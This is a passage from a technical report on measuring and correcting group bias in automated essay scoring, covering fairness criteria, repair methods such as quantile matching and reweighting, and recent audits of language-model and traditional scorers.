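0.05² / (0.05² + 0.089²) = 0.24,

which gives 0.24 × 0.15, or about 0.04 marks. The chance that the true gap exceeds 0.1 marks is about 7%. If gaps above 0.1 are the ones the auditor wants to catch, it makes sense to flag the scorer only if missing such a gap is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm (93% divided by 7%). For a larger group with a standard error of 0.02, the estimate would keep 86% of the measured gap.

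This shrinkage prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide a real problem. If the machine handles group b's dialect unusually badly, the gaps in other groups are a poor guide to group b's gap, but the method still pulls group b's estimated gap towards zero because the group is small.

### Detectable gaps and gaps that matter

An audit's ability to detect a gap depends mainly on the amount of data, but the gap's importance depends on its effect on students. Suppose a machine's scores for essays at the pass mark are normally distributed around that mark with a standard deviation of 0.6. Half of these essays pass, but only 43% of group b's would pass if the machine deducted 0.1 marks from them. That deduction could therefore be serious in an exam that decides who graduates, but trivial in feedback on a draft.

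An auditor can choose the smallest gap that matters before looking at the data, then compare the whole confidence interval with it. With a limit of 0.1 marks and the same standard deviation of 0.6, the results could be:

| Essays from a and b | Measured gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 50 | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.32 | Unclear |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | Large enough to matter |
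| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 to 0.037 | Real, but too small to matter |

On a significance test alone, the scorer in the top row would pass and the one in the bottom row would fail. Johnson and McCaffrey's audit of reading questions had a result like the one in the bottom row. One question failed both tests, although no two groups differed by more than 0.06 marks.

With only 50 essays from group b, the scorer cannot pass this check, because even a measured gap of zero would have an interval from −0.17 to 0.17, which includes gaps that matter. With 500 essays from group a, the auditor would need about 190 from group b at the same rating to rule out a gap of 0.1 marks, and more if the measured gap were not zero.

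## How can a scoring model be made to meet the criteria, and at what cost?

When a scorer fails an audit, its developer can adjust the scores afterwards or train the model differently. For independence, a short formula turns any continuous score into one that satisfies the criterion. If the original score is the best possible prediction, no other adjustment that satisfies it loses less accuracy. Separation has no such formula, but on a scale with a few grades, a developer can satisfy it by changing some grades at random. On finer scales, developers usually train the model to reduce violations.

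### Matching percentiles to achieve independence

Suppose groups a and b are equally large, and an essay from group a has a predicted mark of 4.0, which is the 70th percentile of its group, meaning that 70% of group a's marks are 4.0 or lower. The 70th percentile of group b is 3.4. Quantile matching gives essays at the 70th percentile of either group the average of the two marks, 3.7. Doing this at every percentile gives both groups the same distribution of marks, so independence holds.

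If the groups differ in size, the average is weighted. With 90% of students in group a, both essays would get 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 3.94, so the smaller group's marks move further. For a student in group a with a score of s, the general formula is

new score = Σ p_g × Q_g(F_a(s)),

where the sum runs over all groups g. F_a(s) is the share of group a that scores s or less, Q_g gives the score at that percentile in group g, and p_g is group g's share of all students.

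Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, separately proved that this score has the lowest mean squared error of any score that satisfies independence, provided the original score is the best possible prediction from a student's features and group.

The proof starts from the fact that no score can remove the error left in the best prediction, and any other score adds its own mean squared distance from that prediction. The developer therefore wants to move both groups' scores to a common distribution with as little squared movement as possible. Keeping everyone within a group in order minimises this movement. For example, moving scores of 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 gives a total squared movement of 1 + 1 = 2, while moving the 2 to 5 and the 4 to 3 gives 9 + 1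 = 10. Students at the same percentile of their groups then get the same new score. The new score with the smallest weighted squared distance from their old scores is the weighted average of those old scores.

The resulting distribution is called a Wasserstein barycentre. The Wasserstein distance used here is the root mean squared difference between two distributions at equal percentiles, and the barycentre minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions. Le Gouic and colleagues show that the minimum value of this sum equals the increase in mean squared error from requiring independence.

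In the earlier model, true scores averaged 3.75 in group a and 3.25 in group b, and the group-aware score had a typical error of 0.600. Quantile matching lowers every score in group a by 0.25 points and raises every score in group b by 0.25, which increases the typical error to √(0.36 + 0.0625) = 0.650.

Both groups now average 3.5, which is wrong by 0.25 points for each. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that when the groups' average targets differ, any score that satisfies independence must have a large error in at least one group. If the average targets are 0.5 apart, a shared average score must be at least 0.25 away from one of them.

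Two essays with the same predicted mark can also get different final marks. If group a's marks are 0.6 higher than group b's at every percentile, a predicted 4.0 becomes 3.7 for an essay from group a and 4.3 for one from group b. In the model, the group-aware score gave students in group b 0.18 points less than equally able students in group a. After quantile matching, they get 0.32 points more, so the violation of separation is now larger and in the opposite direction.

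The method is easy to apply because the developer can estimate the percentiles from essays that no human has marked. Chzhen and colleagues proved that the largest remaining gap in pass rates averages at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of unmarked essays from the smaller group. For 10,000 essays, that is 6 percentage points. This limit holds however inaccurate the original scorer is.

Whole grades produce many ties, which Chzhen and colleagues break by adding a tiny random number to every score. This hardly matters for decimal scores, but with whole grades it could give two essays from the same group, with the same original grade, noticeably different marks. It is better to adjust the raw decimal scores and round them afterwards, because scores that are independent of group stay independent when rounded.

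### Turning one score into many cut-off decisions

Agarwal and colleagues build independence into training instead. They put targets and scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and turn each training example into 40 yes-or-no questions, one for each cut-off from 1/40 to 1. Each question asks whether the score should reach that cut-off. For squared error (halved, to simplify the formula), answering yes at a cut-off z for a student whose target is y has a cost of

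c = z − y.

Suppose a student's target is 0.6 and the model must say, for each cut-off, whether the student's score should be at least that high. Answering yes at 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.1, and answering yes at 0.8 raises it by 0.2. Averaged over all cut-offs, these changes give the squared error, apart from a constant and a small rounding error. A model that minimises the average loss therefore also predicts well.

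The algorithm then changes the penalties to reduce gaps between the groups. If too few students in group b reach 0.7, it lowers the penalty for a yes at 0.7 for group b and retrains the model. It repeats this until the gap at every cut-off is below a limit the developer chose. The final scorer picks one of the trained models at random each time it marks an essay, so the same essay could get different marks if it were marked twice.

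Forty questions per student make a large training set, and Agarwal and colleagues ran this version only on their three smaller datasets. They also found a faster approximation, which gives each student an adjusted target and then runs an ordinary regression. The approximation mostly did as well as the full version.

Chzhen and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each cell gives the mean squared error, followed in brackets by the largest gap in pass rates in percentage points:

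| Target | Groups | Ordinary model | Cut-off method | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in American communities | Share of Black residents | 0.020 (45) | 0.029 (13) | 0.033 (8) |
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.046 (11) | 0.050 (4) | 0.064 (2) |
| Grade averages in an American youth survey | Race | 0.055 (55) | 0.065 (7) | 0.070 (3) |
| Final grades at two Portuguese schools | Gender | 3.59 (45) | 3.87 (7) | 4.18 (2) |
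| First-semester grades at a university | Gender | 1.31 (10) | 1.40 (2) | 1.49 (1) |

Quantile matching left smaller gaps on every dataset, but its mean squared error was between 14% (university data) and 65% (crime data) higher than the ordinary model's.

The theory explains only part of this. For the law students, the ordinary model's largest gap was 11 points. If the predictions were roughly bell-shaped with equal spread, the groups' averages were about 0.28 standard deviations apart and the unavoidable increase in error was at most 0.005, but the measured error rose by 0.018. Most of the increase therefore probably came from estimation error or the choice of model settings, and a more careful implementation might avoid it.

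### Why separation needs random changes

Quantile matching would also achieve separation if the developer applied it separately to students at each target value. But the developer would then have to know what mark each essay deserves before adjusting its score, and the scorer's purpose is to estimate that mark. The methods that *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) surveys as related work use barycentres only for demographic parity.

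Hardt and colleagues found a way around this for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose half the applicants in each group are qualified. A classifier accepts 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in group a, but 70% and 30% in group b. The developer can randomly keep or reverse each decision by choosing four probabilities, namely the chance of a final yes after an original yes and after an original no in each group.

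If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best choice is to leave group b's decisions alone and change group a's, keeping 75% of the yeses and turning 25% of the noes into yeses. Group a's true positive rate becomes 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, and its false positive rate becomes 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30%. Equalised odds now holds, but group a's share of wrong decisions has risen from 10% to 30%, and group b's decisions are no more accurate than before.

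Finding the four numbers is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly because the quantity to minimise and the constraints involve only weighted sums of the unknowns.

When the classifier produces a score before the final decision, the developer can do better by adjusting the cut-offs. Each group has up to two cut-offs. Applicants above the higher one pass, those below the lower one fail, and those in between pass or fail at random. Equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rates, requires no randomisation if the scores are continuous, because one cut-off per group is enough.

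### Random adjustment on a grade scale

The same approach works for six grades. The developer chooses, for each group, the probability that an essay with machine grade k gets the final grade j:

q_a(j | k) = P(final grade = j | machine grade = k, group = a).

Separation requires

Σ P(S = k | Y = y, A = a) × q_a(j | k) = Σ P(S = k | Y = y, A = b) × q_b(j | k)

for every target grade y and final grade j, where both sums run over the machine grades k. The average loss is a weighted sum of the same probabilities, so this is still a linear programme. It has 72 unknowns for two groups, instead of four. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same grade satisfies separation, but a useful solution depends on how well the machine grades the worse-served group.

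Suppose the machine is always right about group a but gives 40% of group b's essays a neighbouring grade. One way to restore separation is to misgrade 40% of group a's essays in the same way. Some other violations can be repaired without losing accuracy. For example, if the machine grades every essay in group b exactly one grade too low, and none of these grades would fall below the bottom of the scale, adding one grade back restores separation without randomness.

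Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a yes-or-no target, a developer can get the best fair classifier by adjusting the most accurate score. This works because the estimated chance of a positive outcome contains everything the features reveal about the outcome. The result does not carry over to grades, because a single predicted mark contains less information. A prediction of 3.5 could mean that a 3 and a 4 are equally likely, or that a 1 and a 6 are, and the best fair adjustment might treat the two cases differently.

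The developer also has to estimate how often each true grade gets each machine grade in each group, usually from human ratings. If those ratings contain errors, the adjustment can make a fair machine unfair. In an earlier example, a machine that reported true scores exactly seemed to favour group a by 0.17 marks at every human rating. An adjustment based on those ratings would take marks away from group a.

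Continuous scores and targets require choosing infinitely many probabilities to satisfy infinitely many equations. Rounding both to 40 values gives 3,200 unknowns and 1,560 equations for two groups, and many of the 1,600 combinations of target and machine score would have few or no essays.

A simple repair exists only in special cases. Suppose the evidence in the essay model has a reliability of 0.64 in group a and 0.5 in group b. Adding random noise (standard deviation 0.66 points) to group a's evidence lowers its reliability to 0.5, and the evidence then satisfies separation. As in the yes-or-no example, the repair makes marks less accurate for the group that the scorer measured better.

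### When is separation possible at all?

A useful deterministic score that satisfies separation may not exist. Tang and Zhang (2022) proved this in *Attainability and Optimality* for a family of linear models in which group membership affects an observed feature and possibly an unobserved one, and the target depends only on these features and noise. If the observed feature's random variation and the remaining noise in the target are not both normally distributed, under some smoothness conditions no linear score that uses the feature can satisfy separation, whatever weight it gives to group membership and even with unlimited data.

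For other models without randomness, Tang and Zhang give an exact condition. At each target value, the feature combinations that lead to a given score must be equally common in every group. A model trained only for accuracy would usually meet this condition by coincidence, if at all.

There is an exception when people with the same target have the same distribution of features in every group. Any score based on the features alone then satisfies separation. Essay scoring would meet this condition if equally good essays had the same distribution of features in every group of writers. But a writer's first language or dialect can affect the features of equally good essays, and a model that raises or lowers scores because of these differences will violate separation.

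Tang and Zhang proved that, under mild assumptions, a non-trivial solution always exists if scores are allowed to be partly random, even for continuous targets and group characteristics. "Non-trivial" only means that the score depends in some way on the person's features or group, so the score may still be too inaccurate to use.

### Penalties during training

Tang and Zhang also showed, for yes-or-no decisions, that building equalised odds into training does at least as well as adjusting a finished classifier, and generally better. Most training methods minimise a sum of the form

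prediction error + λ × violation of separation,

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the violation.

Romano and colleagues train the scorer using the random dummy groups from their statistical test. A second model takes each person's score, target and group label, and predicts whether the label is real or a dummy. Training penalises the scorer whenever the second model is right. This works for continuous targets, but the two models are trained against each other, and Romano and colleagues found it hard to choose settings automatically.

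In the simulation they had used to try that test, the penalty reduced the typical error for the minority from about 5 to 3.07, and the test no longer detected a violation. However, the majority's error rose from 1.79 to 3.35 and the overall error from 2.29 to 3.33.

That large loss of accuracy came from the type of model. In the simulated data, the first feature determined the target for the majority and the second for the minority, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model that had each person's group as an input and used the right feature would have had an error of about 1 in both groups, and would have satisfied separation. The simulation used one linear formula for everybody, so fitting one group better meant fitting the other worse. A loss of accuracy measured with one type of model can therefore disappear with another. On real data about the use of medical care and about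 crime, where the models did not use race as an input, Romano and colleagues' method increased the errors only slightly.

### Reweighting the training data

Xi and Yu leave the training method alone and give each training example a weight:

W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

Suppose half of all essays come from group b and 10% of all essays deserve a 5, but only 2% are group b essays that deserve a 5. Each group b essay that deserves a 5 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 2.5, and each group a essay that deserves a 5 gets 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.08 = 0.625. After weighting, top essays are equally common in both groups, so the model can no longer improve its predictions by assuming that group b writes worse essays. For continuous targets, Xi and Yu replace the probabilities with smoothed estimates of how common each combination of group and score is.

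They prove that reweighting achieves separation on the training data if people with the same target have the same distribution of features in every group. But this is Tang and Zhang's exception, in which a model that doesn't use group membership satisfies separation anyway. The proof therefore shows only that reweighting makes a group-aware model stop using group membership.

The experiments are more encouraging, since real data rarely fit the assumption. Xi and Yu measured violations of separation by conditional mutual information, which is zero when separation holds. For law students' grades, the better of their two versions reduced the violation from 0.056 to 0.014, while the mean squared error barely changed (0.073 to 0.074). For crime rates, the violation fell from 0.191 to 0.022 and the error rose from 0.020 to 0.024. Agarwal and colleagues' method, which aims at independence, had the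 same error on the crime data but left a violation of 0.046.

### Constraints on a linear essay scorer

Johnson and McCaffrey, in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book, designed a method for essay scorers that allows for rater error. It applies to scorers that add up weighted features. For each feature, they first estimate how much its average differs between groups at equal true scores. The gap in the final score is then a weighted sum of these differences, so they can choose the most accurate weights that make it zero:

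minimise Σ (H − αX)² subject to Cα = 0,

where α contains the weights, X the features and C the estimated differences.

For example, suppose that at equal true scores, group a averages 0.2 higher than group b on one feature and 0.1 lower on another. The gap is zero if the second feature gets twice the weight of the first. The method can therefore keep two biased features if their biases cancel out. It guarantees only that the average gap is zero on the training data.

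Each group beyond the first adds a constraint, and many constraints can make predictions much worse. Johnson and McCaffrey therefore also tried penalising the size of the gaps, using the reading question with the 0.22-mark gap. They raised the penalty's weight, λ, in nine steps from 1 to 100 million. Their overall measure of the gaps stayed at about 0.11 up to λ = 10,000, fell steeply between 10,000 and 1 million, and ended near zero. At 1 million, most of the unfairness had gone, and the share of true-score variance that the machine explained had fallen from 62% to 60%.

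That is a small loss, but 62% was already poor. Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that it might be best not to use this scorer for the question, or to look for better features. They also warn that removing gaps between racial groups could widen gaps between other groups, such as boys and girls. Another concern they raise is that the method changes the weights regardless of what the features mean, so it might reduce the weight of a feature that reflects good writing and keep one that does not.

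### The frontier between separation and usefulness

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, asked how useful a score can be at each level of violation of separation. Xu measured usefulness by how much information the score gives about the target and, like Xi and Yu, measured the violation by conditional mutual information.

Suppose a developer has two scorers, one more useful and the other fairer, and picks one at random to mark each essay, recording which one was used. The mixture's usefulness and violation are the averages of the two scorers' values, so every point on the straight line between them is possible. Therefore, if the developer always makes the best trade available, each further reduction in the violation sacrifices at least as much usefulness as the last one.

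Xu also examined the case where people with the same target have the same distribution of features in every group. In that case, no score that satisfies separation is more useful than the best score that ignores group membership. The proof also works for squared error, and the essay model meets the condition, so the proof gives the exact increase in error that separation causes in that model. The typical error rises from 0.600 to about 0.61 under separation, and to 0.650 under independence.

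The trade-off is much steeper on some real datasets than on others. On 45,000 bank marketing records, Xu could remove most of the violation with little loss of usefulness, but removing the rest caused a large loss. On the Adult income and COMPAS data, usefulness declined gradually until the violation reached zero. Accepting a very small violation instead of removing it entirely may therefore preserve a lot of accuracy on one dataset but make almost no difference on another.

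Xu's training method estimates the violation by counting, so it needs a target with a limited number of values. In a test with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, the method kept the model fairly accurate as the violation approached zero. Xu excluded Hardt and colleagues' kind of adjustment from this test because the standard versions handle only yes-or-no decisions.

The method would also work on a six-point essay scale, with two reservations. It treats grades as unordered labels, so it ignores whether a violation costs group b one mark or three. And in small samples it overestimates the violation. According to Xu's formula for the version that counts whole grades, the excess is roughly

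(number of target grades) × (number of machine grades − 1) × (number of groups − 1) / 2n.

With six grades, two groups and 1,000 essays, a perfectly fair scorer would seem to have a violation of about 0.015. Xu leaves continuous targets as an open problem.

### Which methods need to know a student's group?

All these methods need group membership for the data used to train or adjust the scorer. Only some also need it for each new essay:

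| Method | Criterion | Needs the group when scoring? | Uses chance when scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | Independence | Yes | Only to break ties |
| Many cut-off problems | Independence | No | Yes |
| Random adjustment of decisions or grades | Separation | Yes | Usually |
| Penalties during training | Separation | No | No |
| Reweighting | Separation | No | No |
| Constrained least squares | Equal averages at equal true scores | No | No |

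A "no" in the third column assumes that the developer has not included group membership among the model's features.

In the essay model, group a's evidence is higher throughout the scale, so a score that simply rises with the evidence cannot have the same distribution in both groups, as independence requires. A model that does not use the group at scoring time can achieve independence only by using other features that reveal the group, such as vocabulary typical of a first language. It then adjusts marks according to how a student writes. A student from group b whose vocabulary resembles group a's would lose marks along with group a, although the adjustment was meant to raise group b's marks.

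## What have recent audits of essay scoring found?

Recent audits have reached different conclusions about whether automated essay scorers treat groups of writers fairly, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The same scorer can have different average errors for two groups yet give similar scores to essays with the same human rating, or the reverse. When auditors compared essays with the same human rating, they found small gaps by sex and race and larger ones by first language. Errors in the human ratings could explain part of these gaps.

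### Trained scorers in 2024

Two audits from 2024 used PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Each essay has a human mark from 1 to 6, and the collection records the writer's sex, race, economic status and disability status, and whether the writer was still learning English.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, tested nine scorers on 20,626 of these essays, which covered 12 topics. They used the three measures from the 2019 speech study, which ask whether group membership explains squared errors, signed errors, and signed errors at equal human rating. For five of the scorers, the table shows on how many topics each measure found a significant difference by economic status:

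| Scorer | Agreement with humans (quadratic weighted kappa) | Squared error | Signed error | Signed error at equal human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, an early language model | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neural network with attention | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SKIPFLOW, another neural network | 0.74 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking support vector machine | 0.58 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

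BERT was the most accurate scorer and looked fair on the first two measures, but it failed the third on three topics. The ranking scorer showed the opposite pattern. One would expect this if the ranking scorer pulled marks towards the middle of the scale, as the "good" simulated scorer in the speech study did.

Yang and colleagues conclude that scorers trained on essays about the topic being marked show more bias by economic status than scorers trained on other topics. This conclusion depends heavily on SKIPFLOW, the only one of the five topic-specific scorers that shows any difference in squared error. Without it, the topic-specific scorers average fewer flagged topics for squared error (0 against 0.5) and signed error (0.5 against 2.25) than the scorers trained on other topics. They still have more only when essays with equal human ratings are compared (2.5 against 1.25).

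In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a language model that can handle long texts, and tested it on 10,356 PERSUADE essays. Before comparing any two groups, they weighted the essays so that both groups had the same distribution of human marks. Girls then scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. English learners and economically disadvantaged students each scored 0.10 lower than their classmates, but these differences were not statistically significant. The audit tests separation, although it compares only averages.

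Rater error could account for the whole gap between Black and white students. Two raters marked every essay, and their agreement was 0.745. If the final mark is as reliable as the average of two such ratings, its reliability is about 0.85. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) analyses half of the collection, and in that half white students' average mark was about half a standard deviation above Black students'. A scorer that reported every true score exactly would therefore seem to favour white students by about 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.07 standard deviations. XLNet may still have treated the groups differently, but this audit cannot show that it did. PERSUADE contains only the final marks, so an outside auditor cannot estimate the rater error from the collection.

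### English learners and prompted language models

Later audits examined general language models that mark essays from written instructions. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with a traditional engine, Project Essay Grade (PEG). They used 541 informative essays by American third and fourth graders, about 40% of whom were English learners. PEG combines more than 800 features of the text in a model trained on past students' essays. Each language model got the rubric, five marked examples and an instruction to act as an experienced rater. Total marks could range from 6 to 30.

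| | PEG | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans, English learners | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Agreement with humans, other students | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Squared error, English learners minus others | 6.29* | −0.08 | 0.66 | 1.50 |
| Error in marks, English learners minus others | 0.69* | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Extra error variance that group explains at equal human rating | 0.6% | 1.0%* | 0.9%* | 1.6%* |

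An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. PEG fails both overall measures but passes the comparison at equal human rating, while the three language models do the reverse. The pattern is similar for the six traits that make up the total, such as organisation and word choice. At equal human rating, each language model has significant differences on five of the six traits and PEG has none.

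Gemini's result is statistically significant and PEG's is not, but the gaps are similar in size. With 40% English learners, Gemini's 0.9% increase in explained variance corresponds to a gap of roughly a fifth of the standard deviation of the scorer's errors, and PEG's 0.6% to roughly a sixth. The sample of 541 essays is too small to establish that Gemini treats English learners worse than PEG does.

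The direction of the gaps is also unclear. Huang and Wilson define the measure in the fourth row using the size of each error without its sign, yet they interpret it as showing over- or under-scoring. If the errors do have signs, PEG's 0.69 could come from pulling marks towards the middle, which would raise English learners' marks because their human ratings are usually low. The language models could have done the same but also given English learners lower marks than equally rated classmates, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The increase in explained variance has no sign, so it can neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

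Rater error probably matters less here than in PERSUADE. Agreement between the two human raters was 0.91, although only 57 essays had a second rating.

### Equalised odds, one grade at a time

*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* describes the measures that essay-scoring researchers usually use, but tests its own scorers with equalised odds. To do this on a six-point scale, it treats each grade in turn as the positive outcome. For a grade of 4, the true positive rate is the share of essays deserving a 4 that get one. The false positive rate is the share of all other essays that get a 4. Written out for any grade k, the requirements are:

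P(S = k | Y = k, A = a) = P(S = k | Y = k, A = b)

P(S = k | Y ≠ k, A = a) = P(S = k | Y ≠ k, A = b).

With two groups and six grades, requiring equal true and false positive rates for each grade gives 12 equalities, compared with 30 for separation. Separation guarantees equal true positive rates, because these compare essays with the same human mark. It doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates, because these merge all the essays that deserve some other grade. Suppose that, in both groups, a scorer gives a 3 to 20% of the essays that deserve a 2 or a 4, and to none that deserve a 1, 5 or 6. If half of group a's essays that don't deserve a 3 deserve a 2 or a 4, the false positive rate for a 3 is 10%. If the share in group b is 80%, the rate is 16%. The scorer therefore fails the requirement even though it treats equally good essays alike in both groups.

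The method also doesn't measure how far off a wrong grade is. Suppose 20% of the essays deserving a 5 get the wrong grade in each group, a 4 in group a and a 1 in group b. The true positive rates for a 5 are equal. The false positive rates for a 4 and a 1 will differ, but the differences would be about as large if group b's essays had got a 3 instead.

The study compared GPT-4o-mini with gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, here trained on PERSUADE essays. These are the gaps between male and female students on three topics, where 0 means no gap and 1 is the maximum:

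| Topic | Scorer | Grade 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones at school | GPT-4o-mini | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Distance learning | GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The electoral college | GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
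| | Gradient boosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The study does not report how the gaps in true and false positive rates were combined into one number. It also gives no confidence intervals, which matter most for the lowest and highest grades because few essays receive those grades.

GPT-4o-mini's zero gaps between groups at grade 6 may be a result of inaccurate marking. The study found that the model struggled to give correct marks at the ends of the scale. If it never gives a 6, the true and false positive rates for that grade are zero in both groups, so there is no gap, even though every essay that deserves a 6 gets too low a mark.

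For English learners, the gaps reached 0.40 on some topics. The most extreme results came from essays on "Seeking multiple opinions", where gradient boosting had a gap of 0.91 between white and other students at grade 5. This topic probably had only seven test essays, because that is the number in the standard PERSUADE split that Kwako and Ormerod describe, and *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* also used the split supplied with the data. Changing the grade of one essay can then move a rate by 50 or even 100 percentage points. This topic therefore adds no real evidence for the study's general conclusion that both kinds of scorer are biased, though that conclusion may be right.

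### First languages in the TOEFL

Another audit, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), compares speakers of different first languages. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an openly available Google model with 27 billion parameters, on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. He then tested the model on 12,100 other TOEFL essays on eight new topics, with 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 languages. The public version of these essays gives human ratings only as low, medium or high, so Gayed converted the model's marks, which went up to 5 in half-point steps, into the same three bands.

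The model put 78% of the essays in the right band. This share varied little between languages, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers, so a check for equal accuracy would find almost nothing. Comparisons within each band look very different:

| First language | Essays that humans rated high | Average machine mark relative to others in the same band, in standard deviations | Medium essays in the right band | High essays in the right band |
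|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The model gave German speakers higher marks than Japanese speakers in the same band. This made it more accurate for German speakers' high essays but less accurate for their medium ones, probably because it placed many of those in the high band. If a university admitted only students whom the model placed in the high band, 86% of German speakers with a high human rating would get in, but only 52% of Japanese speakers with the same rating. That is a large violation of equal opportunity at this cut-off, although overall accuracy was slightly better for Japanese speakers.

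Gayed also grouped the languages by region. In every band, speakers of the four European languages scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was smallest among essays rated low (0.21 points) and larger among those rated high (0.30) or medium (0.33). The mix of languages in the fine-tuning data does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the fine-tuning essays (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers down and Spanish speakers up.

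Gayed warns that the bands are coarse. A high rating can mean anything from 4 to 5, and speakers of European languages may cluster nearer the top of that range. Rater error would create a false gap in the same direction. Both effects would favour groups with high average ratings, and the published results fit this closely. The 11 languages rank in almost the same order by the machine's marks within bands as by their share of essays rated high, with a rank correlation of about 0.96.

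A rough calculation shows how much of the regional gap these two causes could explain. If human ratings are normally distributed within each region, the shares in the three bands imply averages of about 3.6 for European-language speakers and 3.1 for East Asian ones. Suppose the average of two human ratings has a reliability of 0.8. A machine that reported true scores exactly would then show these gaps:

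| Band | False gap to expect | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.22 | 0.30 |

About half of the gap in the low and medium bands, and about three-quarters of the gap in the high band, could therefore be an artefact. If reliability were only 0.6, the false gaps would almost match the measured gaps in the low and high bands, but not in the medium band. Gayed says that settling the question would require the original ratings or a second rating of some of the essays.

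An earlier result suggests that the advantage for German speakers is at least partly real. Gayed reports that in 2025 Liu, Qi and Lu tested a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays from the same collection. The model gave all four language groups higher marks than human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. Random rater error does not distort this result, because the study compared average errors. A scorer that merely pulled marks towards the middle would have favoured German speakers less than the other groups, because their human ratings are high. But Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on essays from the same collection, by speakers of the same four languages.

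*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), an audit of a French certification test, reports no bias by sex, language or writing task on the three measures from the speech study. On essays where human raters had agreed only weakly, however, language explained up to 20% of the variance in squared errors, 15% in signed errors and 11% in signed errors at equal human rating. The paper calls these effects small, but 11% is more than the 6.2% that the 2019 study found for a real speech-scoring engine. Unreliable ratings widen the false gap at equal human rating, so the 11% figure does not necessarily mean that the scorers were less fair on these essays. Rater error would not explain the difference in average signed errors in the same way.

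### Can different training data narrow the gaps?

If a scoring model was trained on few essays from a group, adding more might help. Badola and colleagues at the testing company ETS tried this with synthetic essays. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five PERSUADE essays by students of one race, told the models to guess the race, and asked for new essays in the same style that would earn a given mark. They then trained a small scoring model on 10,875 real essays, with or without the synthetic ones, and tested it on 2,000 others.

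The guesses were poor. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", whatever race the students were. Badola and colleagues therefore made separate training sets from the essays with correct and incorrect guesses. They measured bias by the standardised mean difference, a group's average machine score minus its average human rating:

| Training data | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
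|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| With GPT-4 essays, race guessed correctly | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, race guessed wrongly | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| With GPT-4o essays, race guessed correctly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| With GPT-4o essays, race guessed wrongly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

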